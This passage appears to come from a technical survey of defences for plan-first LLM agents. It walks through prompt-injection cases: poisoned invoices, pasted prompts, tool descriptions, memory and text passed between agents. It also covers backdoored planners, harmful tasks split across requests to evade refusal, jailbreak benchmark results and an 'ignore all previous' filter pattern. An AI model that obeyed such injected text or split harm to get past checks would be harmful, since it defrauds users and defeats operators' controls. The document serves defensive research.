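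| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

MiniMax shows the wrapper's benefit most clearly, because without it the model revealed secrets in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the wrapper hides its contents as designed. The test looked for secrets in the agent's output, so it would have missed leaks through timing, which the paper's guarantee also excludes.

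The researchers also ran AgentDojo's tasks and compared the results with published figures for CaMeL. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. The attack that succeeded against TACIT was a hotel review that the agent quoted to the user. The comparison did not include an unprotected agent, so it is unclear how many attacks the models would have resisted without protection.

| Tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
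|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper describes the two systems' completion rates as comparable, which is fair for banking. But TACIT did much worse than CaMeL on workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini-high, and CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks with Gemini. On a separate benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way.

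TACIT doesn't provide control-flow integrity. Its agent runs the ordinary loop and can write new code after reading an injection. The compiler limits what that code can do, but it can still accept a permitted action with a bad argument. The trusted components are the Scala compiler, the library of capabilities, the program that runs the compiled code, and any local model that reads secrets. The reusable part of the library is only about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is a large program, and its capability tracking is still an experimental feature.

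*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to code that a model writes while a program is running. The program specifies the type of result it needs, such as a number, and the compiler checks all of the model's code before any of it runs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text instead of a number. Python would change the balance before reaching the mistake, whereas LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes. The check doesn't undo a payment if a later step fails for another reason, such as a lost connection.

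LACUNA's code can call the model for more code any number of times unless the developer sets a limit. Without Scala's safe mode, code can still bypass the check through reflection or outside programs. LACUNA can also complete substantially fewer tasks than ordinary tool calling. With DeepSeek's V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calling. The difference is about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par".

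### What a proof covers

In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step from the definitions to the theorem. For label tracking, a useful theorem would cover every operation f in the plan language:

```
label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)  ⊑  label(f(x₁, …, xₙ))
```

An operation's result must be at least as restricted as its inputs combined. If this holds for each operation, it also holds for any value that a plan computes in several steps. The faulty `replace` from the supplier invoice breaks this rule because it takes an untrusted account number and returns one marked as trusted.

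But researchers usually prove such theorems about a model of the interpreter. If the model has a single rule for `replace` that always copies the label, but the real code sometimes loses it, the theorem can be true of the model even though the interpreter is wrong.

To close this gap, developers can prove the theorem about the source code or generate the running code from the verified model. Testing the code against the model with many random plans takes less work and may well catch a bug like this one, but it can't rule out every other bug. Even a proof about the source code depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly. It also proves only what the theorem states, so a theorem about labels doesn't cover timing.

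The type system behind TACIT has machine-checked proofs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* acknowledges that safe mode needs a further argument to show that it delivers what it promises, and lists the compiler and the runtime among the trusted components. LACUNA passed all of the roughly 400 test cases its developers ran, but its guarantee also depends on the Scala compiler being correct. Zhang says that Agent libOS is not a verified sandbox. None of the three projects claims a proof that covers its running code, and the proofs for FIDES and for the formal version of CaMeL are also about formal models.

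Code that deliberately bypasses a language's safety rules needs particular attention. A TACIT library can use forbidden features if a programmer marks it as safe, and that programmer must then show that it is safe. The RustBelt project produced formal proofs for the similar boundary between safe and unsafe code in Rust. For Monty, such a proof would have had to cover the garbage collector as well as the `unsafe` code that relied on it.

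Tests can also leave vulnerable code unchecked. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the component that contained the possible escape. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the project's automatic checks compiled these programs but never ran them, and an outside security researcher found the bug by hand.

### Two bugs, followed through each approach

Rashidi found that papers almost never compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark, so for now the best way to compare them is to trace particular bugs.

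The fraudster behind the £430 invoice could exploit two bugs. The first is the faulty `replace`, which marks the account number as trusted because the invoice contains a space. The second would be in a PDF reader written in C that runs in the interpreter's process. If the fraudster attached a malformed PDF, it could corrupt the process's memory and let them run their own code there.

| Approach | Lost label | Corrupted memory |
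|---|---|---|
| MicroVM with the bank credential inside | missed | contained for the host, missed for the bank account |
| Broker that accepts the interpreter's labels | missed | contained only by the payment limits |
| Broker with its own payee records | stopped, unless the user approves the account | contained: one payment of up to £1,000 to a saved payee |
| Smaller plan language | missed, unless it leaves out `replace` | missed |
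| Compiler that tracks untrusted values | stopped before the run | missed |
| Proof about a model | missed | missed |
| Proof about the running code | stopped, if it covers `replace` | stopped, if it covers the PDF reader |

The microVM does not detect the lost label because the interpreter's payment request is a normal one. The second broker detects the problem because it checks whether the account is among the saved payees, without using the label.

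The compiler row assumes an extension of TACIT, whose wrapper protects secrets. The firm would need a similar wrapper for untrusted values and a `pay` function that accepts only unwrapped account numbers. If the plan used `map` to remove a space from the account number, the number would stay wrapped, and a plan that passed it to `pay` wouldn't compile. The plan couldn't make the payment inside `map` either, because `map` accepts only functions without capabilities. But the invoice total would also be wrapped, so the plan couldn't use it to choose between `pay` and `forward`. Somebody would have to let the plan unwrap the total, and Acme could then steer that choice as before.

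The compiler checks the plan but not the C code that reads the file, so the malformed PDF can still exploit a bug in that code. Running the PDF reader in its own microVM, with no credentials or network access, would contain the bug better than any change to the plan language. The attacker could still make the reader return false text for the invoice, but the interpreter already treats that text as untrusted.

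## Users who ask for harm and planners that write harmful plans

Isolating or verifying the interpreter makes it more likely to carry out the plan correctly, which doesn't help if the plan is harmful. Control-flow integrity (CFI) compares each action with the plan, so a harmful plan passes the check if the agent follows it exactly.

Suppose the firm's agent opens payroll records through one service account, whoever is using it, and the planner writes this:

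```
1  file = payroll_file("Dana")
2  show(file)
```

Three different situations could lead to this plan:

| Who asked | What they typed | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a payroll clerk | "Show me Dana's payroll file." | the clerk may read the file, but wants Dana's home address in order to harass her |
| a salesperson | "Show me Dana's payroll file." | the salesperson has no right to read it |
| Dan, another salesperson | "Show me my payroll file." | the planner confused Dan with Dana |

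The clerk is harming a third party, the salesperson is exceeding their rights within the firm, and Dan did nothing wrong. But the interpreter receives only the plan, not the request or the reason for it. In all three cases, it makes the same two calls through the same account and attaches the same labels, so CFI holds. The premise that the initial task is benign fails for the clerk and the salesperson, while in Dan's case the plan is not faithful to the task, which is another premise.

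### Whether the guarantee should cover the user

Most designs of this kind leave hostile users out of their threat models. Chow and colleagues assume that the user gives Baya a benign task, and Tallam and Miller note the same assumption in CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes an exception, in which the compiler constrains the agent's code even when the user is hostile.

There is a good case for leaving users out. Whether an outsider can add actions to a plan is a precise question that a system can answer without judging what is harmful. If the interpreter also had to judge each request, it would need a language model or a list of forbidden aims, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model or list. People who use an agent with their own accounts could also usually do the same harm by hand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues,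 2026) describes CFI as ensuring that the agent executes only actions the user prescribed. The clerk and the salesperson got what they prescribed, but Dan didn't, even though the formal condition holds for him too.

The point about people's own accounts fails when the agent uses the credentials of its operator, the organisation that runs it. Chow and colleagues call an agent that obeys an injection a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. The salesperson can misuse the same authority just by asking. Dana may never have used the agent and has no say in its policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the broader view that an administrator or developer may set the policy, as well as an authorised user, and that the system should block a prohibited action whatever its cause.

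In the payroll case, without the agent, the payroll system would have denied the salesperson access. The agent provided that access, so the firm can't reasonably treat the request as the salesperson's responsibility alone. The clerk could have opened the file without the agent, though an agent would make it easier to go through hundreds of files. Leaving users out is therefore a sensible limit for CFI as a property, but a poor one for the whole agent if it has more access than its user.

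### Planner error and tampering

Planners can make mistakes when a tool's documentation has gaps or a request is ambiguous. Chow and colleagues found a shopping site whose documentation described product options as optional, but orders for shoes failed without a size. Baya tests each program against simulated responses before running it. If the live run fails, Baya sends the planner a restricted error report so that the planner can repair the program.

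These steps catch programs that crash, but Dan's plan wouldn't crash, because a simulated payroll system would return a file for "Dana" just as it would for "Dan". Foerster and colleagues also put routine steps, such as dealing with cookie notices, in the instructions their planner receives for every task. This saves work, but a mistake in those instructions could affect every plan.

An attacker could also tamper with the planner itself. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) considers attackers who influence a model's training data or the reward signals used in training. Writing θ for the planner's parameters makes the problem clear:

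```
P = Plan_θ(t)
```

CFI stops untrusted content u from affecting the plan P, but P still depends on the planner's parameters θ. A tampered planner could write harmless plans until a request contained a certain word, and then add a payment to the attacker. The interpreter would make that payment because it would lie on a permitted path. Baya's threat model excludes this attack by assuming that the model provider is trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not make that assumption. It relies on policies outside the model, which apply whether the planner has been tampered with or makes a mistake.

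### What misuse benchmarks measure

The planner reads the request before the agent does anything, so it has the first chance to refuse. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) measured how often agents refuse. They wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and expanded them to 440 with variants. Each task required several calls to simulated tools. An agent's harm score is the share of grading criteria it met, so both refusal and incompetence lower the score.

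The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The jailbreak was one fixed template, which the researchers used on every model.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

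In AgentHarm, most models refused less often when the software forced them to make a tool call. A planner that has to output a program may also refuse less often, unless the plan language gives it a way to refuse. Some models in AgentHarm refused only after they had made several tool calls. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance has no opportunity to refuse at that later stage.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested a system that adds a separate safety-reasoning step and makes refusal one of the available actions. Without these changes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful request. With them, both refused over 90% of harmful requests, while GPT-4o still completed 93% of benign tasks and GPT-5 completed 99%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of harmful requests in AgentHarm, so the starting rate depends on the setup. The improvement within one setup is still good evidence for giving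 planners an explicit way to refuse.

No AgentHarm scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public, but Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested several recent models on 253 harmful tasks of their own. Six of their seven agents, including those running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when the request stated the whole aim. None of the six fully completed more than 2.8% of the tasks. The low completion rate also reflects how hard the tasks were, since a small Llama model with its safety training removed refused none and still completed none.

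OS-Harm covers agents that operate a desktop computer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) adopts its definition of a harmful action as one that breaks the usual rules on acceptable use, exposes a user's private information, weakens the system's security or corrupts data. Showing Dana's file to the salesperson would count. But the OS-Harm cases in COBRA's tests were injections, so COBRA's success on them isn't evidence about users who ask for harm.

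Refusal rates also vary with the setting. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a refusal score of 85% in one test and never refused in another. In the second test, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, and 13 of its refusals came after it had identified its environment as production. A planner without access to the environment would not get that cue unless it was in the request.

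A model may also refuse a harmful request only because it lacks the tools to carry it out. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models AgentHarm's prompts and separated refusals that cited harm from those that cited missing tools. The second kind would probably disappear once the planner had the tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open models on harmful requests. After the models had made a tool call, a judge rated 74.5% of their outputs harmful on average, or 59.5% by a stricter standard. This suggests that a system shouldn't rely on a model to refuse after it has started to act.

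None of this helps much with the payroll requests. The clerk and the salesperson typed the same words, so a planner that doesn't know their roles will probably treat both requests the same way. It has no basis for refusing Dan, because the file appears to be his own.

### Rules and credentials that the user cannot change

The firm could write a policy like this:

```
payroll_file(person):  allow if person = current_user
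                       or current_user is in payroll_staff
in all other cases:    block
```

The interpreter has to take `current_user` from the firm's login system, not from the plan or the request. The policy then blocks both the salesperson and Dan. It doesn't block the clerk, who is allowed to read payroll files.

The last line matters because the policies for invoices required the user's approval in all other cases. That protects an honest user against an outsider, but the salesperson would approve their own request. Tallam and Miller propose multi-factor approval for the riskiest actions, which proves who is approving but not that they are entitled to. The firm would need approval from somebody else, such as a payroll manager. Dan, however, would probably notice the mistake if he were asked "Open Dana's file?"

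Much of the work on agent permissions is about letting users decide what agents may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 user-level permission systems and finds no stated threat model in six of them. Its classification includes agents that are benign but fallible, which would cover Dan's case. But if the user can grant a permission, requiring it can't protect the operator from that user.

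Foerster and colleagues argue that people can't set every policy by hand, because policies take expertise to write and users differ in what they want to share. The payroll rule is easier to write because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and the firm presumably already knows who works in payroll, though someone could still list the wrong people.

Some harmful plans contain only permitted actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find out why a software release failed. It goes on to select a version that nobody has reviewed and sends live traffic to it. Every step is on the list of permitted actions, so a policy that checks each tool separately would allow them all. An operator could write a rule about the combination instead:

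```
u = the selected version is unreviewed
p = live traffic goes to the selected version
block any action that would make both u and p true
```

In the paper's example, the agent changes its goal during the run, and the proposed system rejects the new goal before any traffic moves. An agent with a fixed plan can't change its goal partway through, but its planner could write the same sequence into the plan at the start. The rule above would stop the sequence in either case.

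The firm can also limit the agent's credentials. If the agent opens payroll records with each user's own login, the payroll system will block the salesperson even if the planner, the policy and the interpreter all fail. Work that runs overnight, when nobody is logged in, would need a separate account with narrow rights. Those rights should depend on the job or the person's role. If they depended on what the request seemed to need, a harmful request would be given the access required to carry it out.

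| Defence | Clerk | Salesperson | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the planner | only if the request reveals the aim | possibly, but it may refuse honest clerks too | unlikely to help |
| Approval by the user | no help | no help | works if the prompt names Dana |
| Operator's payroll rule | no help | blocks | blocks |
| User's own login | no help | blocks | blocks |

For the clerk, the firm would have to rely on the methods it uses against misuse by trusted staff, such as daily limits on how many files one person can open and regular reviews of access records. A plan-first agent makes those reviews somewhat easier because it can store each request with a short program listing everything the agent planned to do.

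### Facts the planner cannot see

Suppose Dana's payroll file contains a note saying that nobody may disclose her address because of threats against her. The planner writes its plan before the agent opens the file, so it can't take the note into account. More generally, a planner that can't see the environment may lack the facts that show a task is harmful.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle facts like these when they can see them. In one task, a user asks the agent to handle a colleague's request to book a spa session for Mei. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to Mei's client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, and nobody involved has bad intentions. The benchmark has 600 such scenarios. Each has a safe version, such as one with a cooler tub, and a version in which the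 user's request states the danger.

General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The same models completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the safe versions, so they weren't just refusing every task.

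The agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, but a planner that fixes its plan in advance would have read none of those pages. When Zhou and colleagues removed the fact about the person, such as Mei's pregnancy, the agents confirmed as they did in the safe version. A planner that can't read the client record would presumably confirm too.

Seeing the facts often didn't prevent harm, though. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, one version of DeepSeek's model wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the action anyway. Hiding the facts from a planner like that may not lose much protection. The loss would be greater with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol, which took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. But some of their caution came from doing less work, since three of the five configurations of these models completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the safe versions.

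A fixed plan could compensate by having the quarantined model check the record for any reason not to go ahead, and stopping if there is one. A false alarm would block one booking, and a missed warning would leave the agent no worse off than without the check. The operator could require this step before every booking, so that it didn't depend on the planner to include it. Zhou and colleagues' results are encouraging, because models that took the harmful action often recognised the danger when asked directly about the same pages. An attacker who controlled part of the record could still hide the warning.

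This difficulty follows from how a plan-first agent works, but its size is unknown. SEAM tested agents that could see the screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* also tests instructions that seem harmless until the agent carries them out, and its agents can see the screen too. No published test seems to measure how much more often a plan-first agent causes such harm than these agents do.

### Harm divided between requests

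A user can also hide a harmful aim by splitting it into several requests that look harmless, then combining the results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) explains that this needs no jailbreak, because no single request gives the model a reason to refuse.

Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o split their 253 tasks, which included tampering with invoices and salaries, into an average of six requests each. Three safety filters that checked each request by itself rated about 97% of the requests harmless. The agents received the requests one at a time and had no memory of earlier ones, but changes to files and databases remained.

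| Agents | Outcome | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Six agents | fully completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | fully completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A divided task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it. The agents therefore had about six chances to refuse each task, yet they refused far less often than when given the whole task. For every model, at least 67.9% of the divided attacks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking.

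CFI doesn't address divided tasks because it applies to one plan at a time. If a user splits a harmful task into six requests, the agent can follow all six plans exactly and still do the harm. Labels that record who may read each file could help if they persist between runs. Suppose a firm's rules stop a salesperson from viewing payroll files but, by an oversight, not from copying them. The salesperson asks the agent to back up the payroll folder to a shared drive, and the next day asks to see one of the copied files. If the copy keeps the original's list of permitted readers, the interpreter can still block the second request. If labels are lost at the end of each run, the interpreter can't distinguish the copy from any other file on the drive.

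Another defence is to judge a user's recent requests together. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid this by using several accounts or several models. An employer can link requests to one person more easily than a public service can, since its staff normally log in under their own names, but it can't see what they ask other companies' models.

*SafeFlow* (2026) covers a related case in which the planner itself splits one malicious request among several agents. Its system reconstructs how tasks, messages and tool calls depend on each other, then checks the whole workflow. A fixed plan already shows all the steps of one request in one place, so a reviewer wouldn't have to reconstruct them, but would still have to connect requests made on different days.

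No one seems to have published a test of divided tasks on a plan-first agent. Kothamasu and colleagues used OpenHands, in which the agent can react to each result as it works. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) used 600 harmful aims, but had models answer questions instead of carrying out plans, and judged which of two models gave the more useful answers. Plan-first agents would probably also refuse divided tasks less often, because their planners would read the same harmless-looking requests. Their completion rates are harder to predict, since fixed plans fail more often on complicated tasks and an operator's policies could block some of the steps.

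## Instructions the planner trusts but the user did not write

An honest user can also set a harmful plan in motion if somebody else wrote part of what the planner reads. The initial task t usually contains more than the words the user typed:

```
t = typed text + pasted text + tool descriptions
    + requests from other agents + saved memory
P = Plan(t)
```

Control-flow integrity protects an agent only against untrusted content it reads after planning, so it doesn't stop an attacker who gets text into the instructions the planner trusts.

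Such an attacker can also get past the label checks. In *SPA*, every value written directly into a plan, like the 500 in the invoice plan, inherits the label of the user's request. If an attacker's account number is part of the request, the interpreter labels the number as trusted.

### Pasted prompts and pre-filled links

Suppose a fraudster posing as Acme's accounts department sends the user a ready-made prompt for AI assistants, and the user pastes it into the agent. Most of it is sensible advice on handling invoices, but one line gives a false account number for Acme. The planner then writes the usual plan with one change:

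```
3  account = "20445566"        (instead of saved_payee("Acme"))
```

The plan has no extra step. The policy on `pay` allows the payment because the account counts as trusted and the amount is under £1,000, so the interpreter pays the fraudster without asking the user. A pre-filled link can have the same effect. Some assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a prompt already in the text box, and a user who presses Enter submits a request that somebody else wrote.

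Tallam and Miller propose screening the prompt before the planner receives it. Their filter would check the reputation of any web addresses, look for phrases such as "ignore all previous", and measure how unusual the text is. They report that the filter took under 5 milliseconds in internal tests, but give no detection rate. The false account number would probably pass, since it contains no web address and no suspicious phrase.

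Screening also relies on a fallible classifier, which plan-first designs were meant to make unnecessary. Attackers can reword a prompt until it passes, as AutoDojo did to get injections past the PIGuard filter. A missed injection does more damage here than in an email, because it reaches the planner instead of a quarantined model. Screening may still be useful against careless attacks, but it can't guarantee protection.

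A system can instead decide whether to trust text based on how it arrived. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with persistent memory. It treats what the user types as trusted, but stores pasted text as untrusted and hides it from the planner. The false account number would then need the user's approval before it could reach `pay`. Text pre-filled by a link would need the same treatment, since the user didn't type it either.

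This rule is easy to enforce because it depends on the input channel, not the content, but the channel is only a rough guide to who wrote the text. The fraudster's account number becomes trusted if the user retypes it, and the planner can't read a long request that the user wrote in another program and pasted in.

### Tool descriptions

A planner needs descriptions of its tools before it can write a plan, so anyone who writes a description can add text that the planner will read. Plan-first agents may be more exposed than ordinary ones because their tool descriptions must also include output formats, which makes the descriptions longer.

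SPA can run in two modes. In the first, the planner reads the installed tools' own descriptions, and *SPA* acknowledges that a malicious description may influence the plan. In the second, SPA plans from the user's request alone and matches the steps to installed tools afterwards, as ACE does.

The second mode made the agent much less useful. With label checks off, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks in the first mode and 14.1% in the second, where about three quarters of the runs ended because no installed tool matched. The approach itself may not be the cause of the low score, since the tests used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and ACE did much better on a different benchmark. All the attacks in these tests were in tool outputs, so the results don't show how either mode handles poisoned descriptions.

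Another remedy is to pin each description after somebody has approved it. The operator computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes:

```
at approval:     pinned = hash(name, description, input format, output format)
before planning: load the tool only if hash(current version) = pinned
```

Pinning a tool's description catches a server that presents a harmless description for review and changes it later. It doesn't help if the reviewer missed a harmful sentence in the first version, or if the server changes the tool's behaviour while leaving the description alone. Every genuine update also needs a new review, and a reviewer who gets many of them may start approving without reading. Even so, pinning takes little effort and requires no judgement while the agent is running, so it is probably the best first step for a firm that relies on other companies'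 tools.

### One agent's output as another agent's request

Suppose the firm splits the work between agents, and the invoice agent asks a mail agent to forward Acme's email:

```
mail_agent("Forward this to Dana: " + email.text)
```

The invoice agent's planner wrote this line without seeing the email, and the interpreter runs it as written. But the mail agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads everything Acme wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

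The demonstration used three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents' plans stayed the same, but the third agent's planner received the instruction as part of its request and added a call to send the email. Each agent followed its own plan, so CFI held for each one but not for the system as a whole.

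The researchers also proved that in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some user request will make one agent's plan depend on untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call a tool and pass the result on. The agent that calls the untrusted tool can send the result to a child agent or, if it has none, return it to its parent, which can include it in a second request.

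Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the poisoned data. OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, uses public data to make a database agent open a private database. It failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents two parts:

```
mail_agent("Forward the supplied text to Dana",
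           variables = {"text": email.text})
```

The mail agent's planner reads only the first part. The interpreter rejects a call if the first part depends on any tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the values in the second part. The mail agent can then use those values without its planner seeing them.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

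| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745. All the successful ones used boundary laundering, which supports the researchers' explanation. But AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to exploit the boundary, so the 0.2% figure is weak evidence of how well an attacker who targets it would do. The rule that the interpreter enforces and the three-agent attack are better evidence for multi-CaMeL.

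Most of the lost utility came from CaMeL itself. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some tasks failed because an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead. The parent's plan was already fixed, so the parent continued with the wrong data.

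Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Agents that share a memory or send messages in a loop need further rules. The tests ran without policies on data, so they measured only whether attackers could add actions. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Such a value could enter the part of the request that the next planner reads.

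### A Monday invoice paid on Tuesday

An attack can be stored in an agent's memory and take effect later. In the example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to find Acme's invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user types "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent loads its notes into the planner's prompt, the planner receives the instruction as part of the initial task. Even if the planner doesn't follow it, the plan may still send the payment to the attacker's account.

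SPA divides each saved result into three parts. It stores the value and the label where the planner can't see them, and shows the planner only a description: the format of the result, what it represents, why the agent fetched it and which request produced it. On Tuesday the planner can recognise the invoice from this description and write:

```
1  invoice = retrieve(saved result 1)
2  pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
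```

The `retrieve` step restores Monday's untrusted label. SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it, so it rejects the plan if `pay` requires trusted input.

But SPA, like the basic rule in FIDES, would also reject an honest payment, because each tool has one minimum trust level for all its arguments. Even with the saved payee's account number, the untrusted amount would block the payment. If the firm lowered the requirement for `pay` to allow an untrusted amount, it would also allow an untrusted account number. The paper suggests separate requirements for each argument as future work. The invoice policy in the earlier sections treats the account and the amount this way.

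The researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and again used GPT-5.4-nano.

| What the planner sees of saved results | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| the values themselves | off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| descriptions only | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| descriptions only | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the values reduced utility only slightly. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The label checks caused most of the lost utility by stopping about 45% of runs.

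The security figures show much less. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could see the saved values, so SPA had little risk to reduce. The 0.2% in the last row is about two of the 949 attacks, and the paper reports two runs in which AgentDojo recorded a success although SPA had rejected the plan. The paper acknowledges that these attacks only weakly test delayed poisoning of memory. Its case for hiding saved values therefore depends on the design, since a planner can't follow instructions it never receives.

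That argument assumes that the user's requests, the policies and the labels are trustworthy, and that the descriptions of saved results contain no text from attackers. In SPA's first mode, a planner that has read a poisoned tool description writes some of these descriptions, and the tool itself supplies the output format. A malicious tool might therefore influence later plans through these descriptions, a route that the tests did not cover.

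### PerMIT's proofs about memory

When a value isn't trusted enough, SPA ends the run, while PerMIT lets the user approve it. PerMIT's planner works step by step and sees untrusted memory only as numbered placeholders. If the planner tries to use a placeholder in a sensitive tool call, the software shows the user the exact value, its source and the tool. If the user approves, the software stores a trusted copy for use with that tool, and the original stays untrusted. The user can also approve a text for the planner to read.

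Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, action integrity, covers every argument that reaches a sensitive tool. The user must either have typed that exact value or have approved it, character for character, for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two runs with the same typed input, the same trusted memory at the start and the same random choices, but any difference at all in untrusted content:

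```
Display(run 1) = Display(run 2)   ⟹   Behaviour(run 1) = Behaviour(run 2)
```

Display is everything the software showed the user for review, plus the user's decisions. Behaviour includes the planner's operations and tool calls. This is a weaker form of integrity noninterference because untrusted memory can still change what the agent does, but only through something that appeared on the user's screen.

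The researchers checked the proofs for a single user in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The Lean check doesn't cover approving many values at once during a full run or sharing memory between users. The paper gives conventional proofs for both. The Lean files are available only on request until publication. The theorems assume that the software labels each value by its source, never alters a stored value and displays values faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that an approval reflects what the user wants. Neither theorem covers timing or compromised software.

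An approval in PerMIT applies to a value and a tool, not to a particular transaction. If the user has approved one supplier's account number for `pay` and, separately, a £990 payment to another, the agent could pay £990 to the first supplier without asking again. Both values satisfy the theorem, although the user never approved them together.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction in an agent's memory and a later conversation on a sensitive subject triggers it. Without a defense, the attack success rate ranged from 0% in some configurations, including every one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 80% for Kimi K2.5 with two kinds of memory. With PerMIT, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models when a language model decided on each approval. But the rate was still only 0% to 10% when the software approved every request, so most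 of the protection in this test came from something other than the approval decisions.

Approval by a model also blocks legitimate work. When each main model judged its own agent's requests, it wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of benign ones, and two small Qwen models wrongly rejected 8% to 32%. For the three models with published counts, the software made about one approval request per benign task. The paper doesn't measure how quickly or carefully people would review these requests.

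The researchers also found a bug in the benchmark's own "provable" defence. Its email search recorded that the agent had read untrusted text, but the check on outgoing email looked for that record in a different place. With GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two kinds of memory. A similar mistake could stop PerMIT's theorems from holding in practice.

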